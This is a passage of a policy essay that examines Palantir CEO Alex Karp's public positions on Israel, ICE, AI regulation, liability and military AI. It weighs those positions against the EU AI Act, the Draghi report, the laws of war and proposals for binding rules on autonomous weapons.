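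Karp answers objections about Israel by saying he is acting on principle. In March 2024 he told CNBC that his public support for the country "definitively was not an economic decision". CTech reported that he said in the same interview that the question was bigger than Israel: "Do you believe in the West?" This explains which side he is on, but people who also support Israel could still want to know what Palantir's software does in Gaza and who checks its suggestions before a strike.

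Karp's answer on ICE has a similar gap. His remarks to Eisen on illegal immigration amount to an argument for deportation, but don't address Spiers' concern about pooling data on Americans, most of whom ICE has no reason to pursue.

Karp has called critics who describe Palantir's technology as a surveillance tool "parasitic", according to Fortune. That same month, he acknowledged the dangers of surveillance to Axios but saw a Chinese lead as the greater threat to Americans' rights. Echols describes him as a passionate supporter of civil liberties and traces his friendship with Peter Thiel partly to that shared belief, so his concern may well be sincere. But even if a Chinese lead would be worse for Americans' rights, the United States could try to stay ahead and still limit what ICE may do with the data it collects.

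## Karp on regulating AI, and the case for binding rules

The published accounts of the two CNBC interviews don't record Karp arguing against regulating AI. Neither CNBC's description of the Sorkin episode nor its written report on the Eisen interview, which NBC Chicago carried, mentions the subject. The closest he comes is hoping that Washington would protect American innovation from theft, which is a request for government action. He may have said more about regulation on air, but the evidence for his views on it comes from other occasions, when he was less hostile to it than his call to "run faster" suggests.

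### What Karp asked for before the interviews

In January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, Karp told CNBC from Davos that technology companies must follow the rules. He set out a fuller position in a *New York Times* essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023). By then, more than 33,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. Karp called the idea "misguided" and suspected that some of its supporters didn't trust the public to weigh the risks.

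Yet he also wrote that nobody really knows how large language models work, including the people who build them. He asked for a "regulatory framework" to limit how far AI programs could connect themselves to power grids, defense and intelligence networks, and air traffic control. Such a rule might well have applied to Palantir, whose business is connecting AI to other systems.

After the US Senate held a closed forum on AI in September 2023, Karp placed himself in a "third camp" of people who think AI is dangerous but expect adversaries to build it if the West doesn't. He returned for a session on national security that December, six weeks before he met Sorkin. His prepared text, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), is the best evidence of his views on regulation at the time of the first interview.

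He told the senators that without proper "legislative, ethical, and regulatory standards", the dangers of AI might outweigh its benefits. He said a pause would be unwise and impossible. He wanted each industry to have its own rules because no single standard could suit every use, but he said general standards might also be necessary. He wanted humans to keep oversight of AI in war.

Karp wanted the Pentagon to raise its spending on AI from $1.8 billion (about 0.2% of its budget) to $8.42 billion (1%). He also suggested that Congress require the Pentagon to buy AI software from commercial suppliers whenever they had a suitable product. He supported regulation in principle, but he named no practice that Congress should prohibit, and the only laws he described in any detail would have brought more business to companies like Palantir.

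### Self-restraint, Europe and open models in 2026

By March 2026 Karp was involved in a dispute over limits on military AI. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, mainly through Palantir's software. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the Pentagon refused to accept safeguards against using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

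Mathews (2026) interviewed Karp during the quarrel for *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. Karp said he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, but he wanted technology companies to set them through a consortium. He said the military should have "wide license". He would support "very heavy" legal constraints on military AI if he knew that China, Russia and Iran wouldn't build it, but he considered it a fact that they would.

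In July, Karp told Fox Business that Europe was "a template for what doesn't work" and that he had watched the continent "regulate itself out of business". *Palantir CEO Alex Karp warns US not to copy Europe's AI regulations* reports that in the same interview he said he was obviously not in favor of having no regulation and had "no doubt" that the United States would end up regulating AI. He cared about who wrote the rules, whether they understood the technology and whether America would still win, but he didn't propose any rules himself.

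Karp was more definite in opposing a ban on open-weight models. Palantir, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an open letter on open models that month, but Anthropic did not. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*). But he disputed that giving everyone access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

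In computer security, for example, defenders and criminals can use the same free model to look for holes in a company's software, and the criminals may find them first. Who gains more depends partly on how quickly the defenders can fix the holes. Karp's point that nobody can take back a published model is a good reason not to ban models that are already public, but it is also a reason to test new ones carefully before release.

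### Liability and nationalization

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in developing the most advanced AI so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, and two days later President Trump dismissed fears of rogue AI as a "hoax". Tech Times UK (2026) reports that Eisen, interviewing Karp again on 17 September, asked where he stood. Karp began by saying that his customers were "livid" because AI companies were absorbing their data and business methods into models that their competitors could use.

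He then offered a theory about why the laboratories were talking about catastrophe. In remarks quoted in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability* (Novak, 2026), Karp reasoned that a company that admits its product could do enormous harm is exposed to unlimited liability. No investor could accept that, he argued, so the company would have to ask the government to take over the risk, perhaps in return for half the business. Karp thought companies should first have to say what they were doing about the dangers they had disclosed. *Palantir-vd:ns radikala lösning* (Stenlund, 2026) likewise reports that he wanted clear rules and companies to answer first for their own actions.

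In Novak's longer quotations, Karp attributes the wish for nationalization to the laboratories and warns that carrying it out might "collapse the whole market". He inferred this wish only from what they stood to gain. The quotations don't support Stenlund's Swedish headline, which presents nationalization as Karp's own "radical solution". Karp also doubted that the laboratories would ever file the papers needed to sell shares to the public, but Anthropic's amended filing of November 2026 shows that at least one did.

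Karp had been warning of nationalization for months, though his reasons varied. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, reported that he raised it in March during the Pentagon dispute. In June he told CNBC that full nationalization would become the mainstream position of the American left within two years, according to Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*. In that account, the pressure came from politicians such as Bernie Sanders, who wanted half of the AI companies. By September Karp was saying that the companies themselves wanted nationalization.

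Since 2023 Karp has held that AI is dangerous, that pausing it would be a mistake and that somebody will have to regulate it. He has changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about who should deal with the danger. He asked Congress for standards in 2023, but in 2026 he talked mostly about companies restraining themselves and customers suing them. His audience may explain part of this change, since in 2023 he was addressing senators who wanted to legislate, and in 2026 his biggest customer was the government of a president who did not want legislation.

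### Did regulation cause Europe's lag?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sorts systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It places few or no requirements on most other systems. The bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT followed in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

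So when Karp said in July 2026 that Europe had regulated itself out of business, the Act's heaviest rules for business did not yet apply. He had already called Europe's startup scene "anemic" in January 2024, before the Act became law, so the Act can't have caused that lag, though it may hold European companies back in future.

Karp could reply that he meant European regulation in general, including the strict data-protection law that has applied since 2018. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gives this broader claim some support in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he thought this burden was especially hard on small companies.

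But Draghi gave several other causes. European startups have trouble raising money, since the EU's share of global venture capital is about 5%, compared with 52% for the United States. They also have to expand across a market that is still divided along national lines. Nearly 30% of the European startups founded between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth over a billion dollars moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Companies in Europe also pay two to three times the American price for electricity, which matters for data centers. Repealing the AI Act would not solve these problems. Solving some of them might even require more EU law, because one European rule is easier for a growing company to follow than 27 national ones.

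Karp himself doesn't always blame regulation. Two weeks before the Fox appearance, Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer, released an interview in which Karp blamed "technically illiterate bureaucrats" and a habit of moralizing about technology. According to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, he said the moral objections to Palantir are "way downstream of the competence problem." This is closer to Draghi's view that Europe has several problems at once, though Draghi says much more about money and markets.

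Some of what Karp calls a European failure is reluctance to buy from Palantir, and a country that chooses another supplier, or waits, is not necessarily behind in AI. In February 2026, when he criticized Europe and Canada for slow adoption, Fortune objected that many governments there prefer domestic suppliers for critical systems and give more weight to privacy. Karp also said that Palantir "really doesn't have the bandwidth" for difficult work outside America.

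### Does AI law restrain armies?

The EU's AI Act doesn't restrict the military use of AI. Article 2 excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the better framework for the use of lethal force. If someone also uses a military system for civilian purposes or policing, the Act applies to that use. The Act therefore wouldn't apply to an army that used Palantir's software to choose targets, but it bans police from predicting crimes solely by profiling people.

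This weakens any argument that the United States must avoid European-style regulation because China won't slow down. A country could adopt the entire AI Act and still build every weapon Karp wants. He does have a partial answer. Armies increasingly use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so a law that slowed those models would slow military AI too. That is a reason to be careful with rules for model developers, but it has little bearing on rules for hiring software.

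When Karp gave the two interviews, no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war applied to them. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and may not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military gain. The Pentagon also had a directive, updated in January 2023, which requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

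### The case for binding rules

Chatham House's *How to deal with military AI’s Oppenheimer moment* (2023) replies directly to Karp's essay. The London think tank argues that deregulating the technology "carries too high a risk" and that Karp ignores Robert Oppenheimer's deep concerns about starting a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Karp does mention Oppenheimer's remorse after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but he leaves out the arms race, which is the part relevant to his own proposal.

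António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, made a more specific proposal in October 2023. They asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and how long they may operate. Armies could still use AI to analyze intelligence or plan missions.

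Karp is closer to this position than he sounds. He admits that nobody fully understands the most advanced models, and he wants the machine to remain "subordinate to its creator". Armies also have reasons not to field weapons they can't predict. But it is hard to check that other countries comply. Inspectors can't easily tell whether a drone waits for a human to approve its target, and a software update could change that overnight. Until such limits can be verified, Karp's condition for accepting "very heavy" constraints will be hard to meet.

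His preference for liability over safety rules has a different weakness, which the economist Steven Shavell described in 1984. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to prevent harms that exceed the company's worth. Suppose a laboratory worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the laboratory's expected loss is only $5 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than $5 billion to remove the risk, even though removing it would be worth $100 billion to society.

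Liability suits the complaint of Karp's customers, who know what they have lost and can sue a company that is able to pay. It does much less about the catastrophes Amodei was warning of. It is weaker still for open-weight models, because the person who misuses one may have no money and its developer may be in China, beyond the practical reach of an American court. For catastrophes, governments need rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

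The case for binding rules is easiest to make for domestic uses of AI. Karp says he wants limits there. Competition with China is no reason to leave those limits voluntary. When Anthropic tried to insist on a contractual limit on mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared the company a risk and could turn to its competitors. A law would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers. Karp told Mathews that the Pentagon had no plans to use these products domestically, and if he is right, the law would restrict the Pentagon very little.
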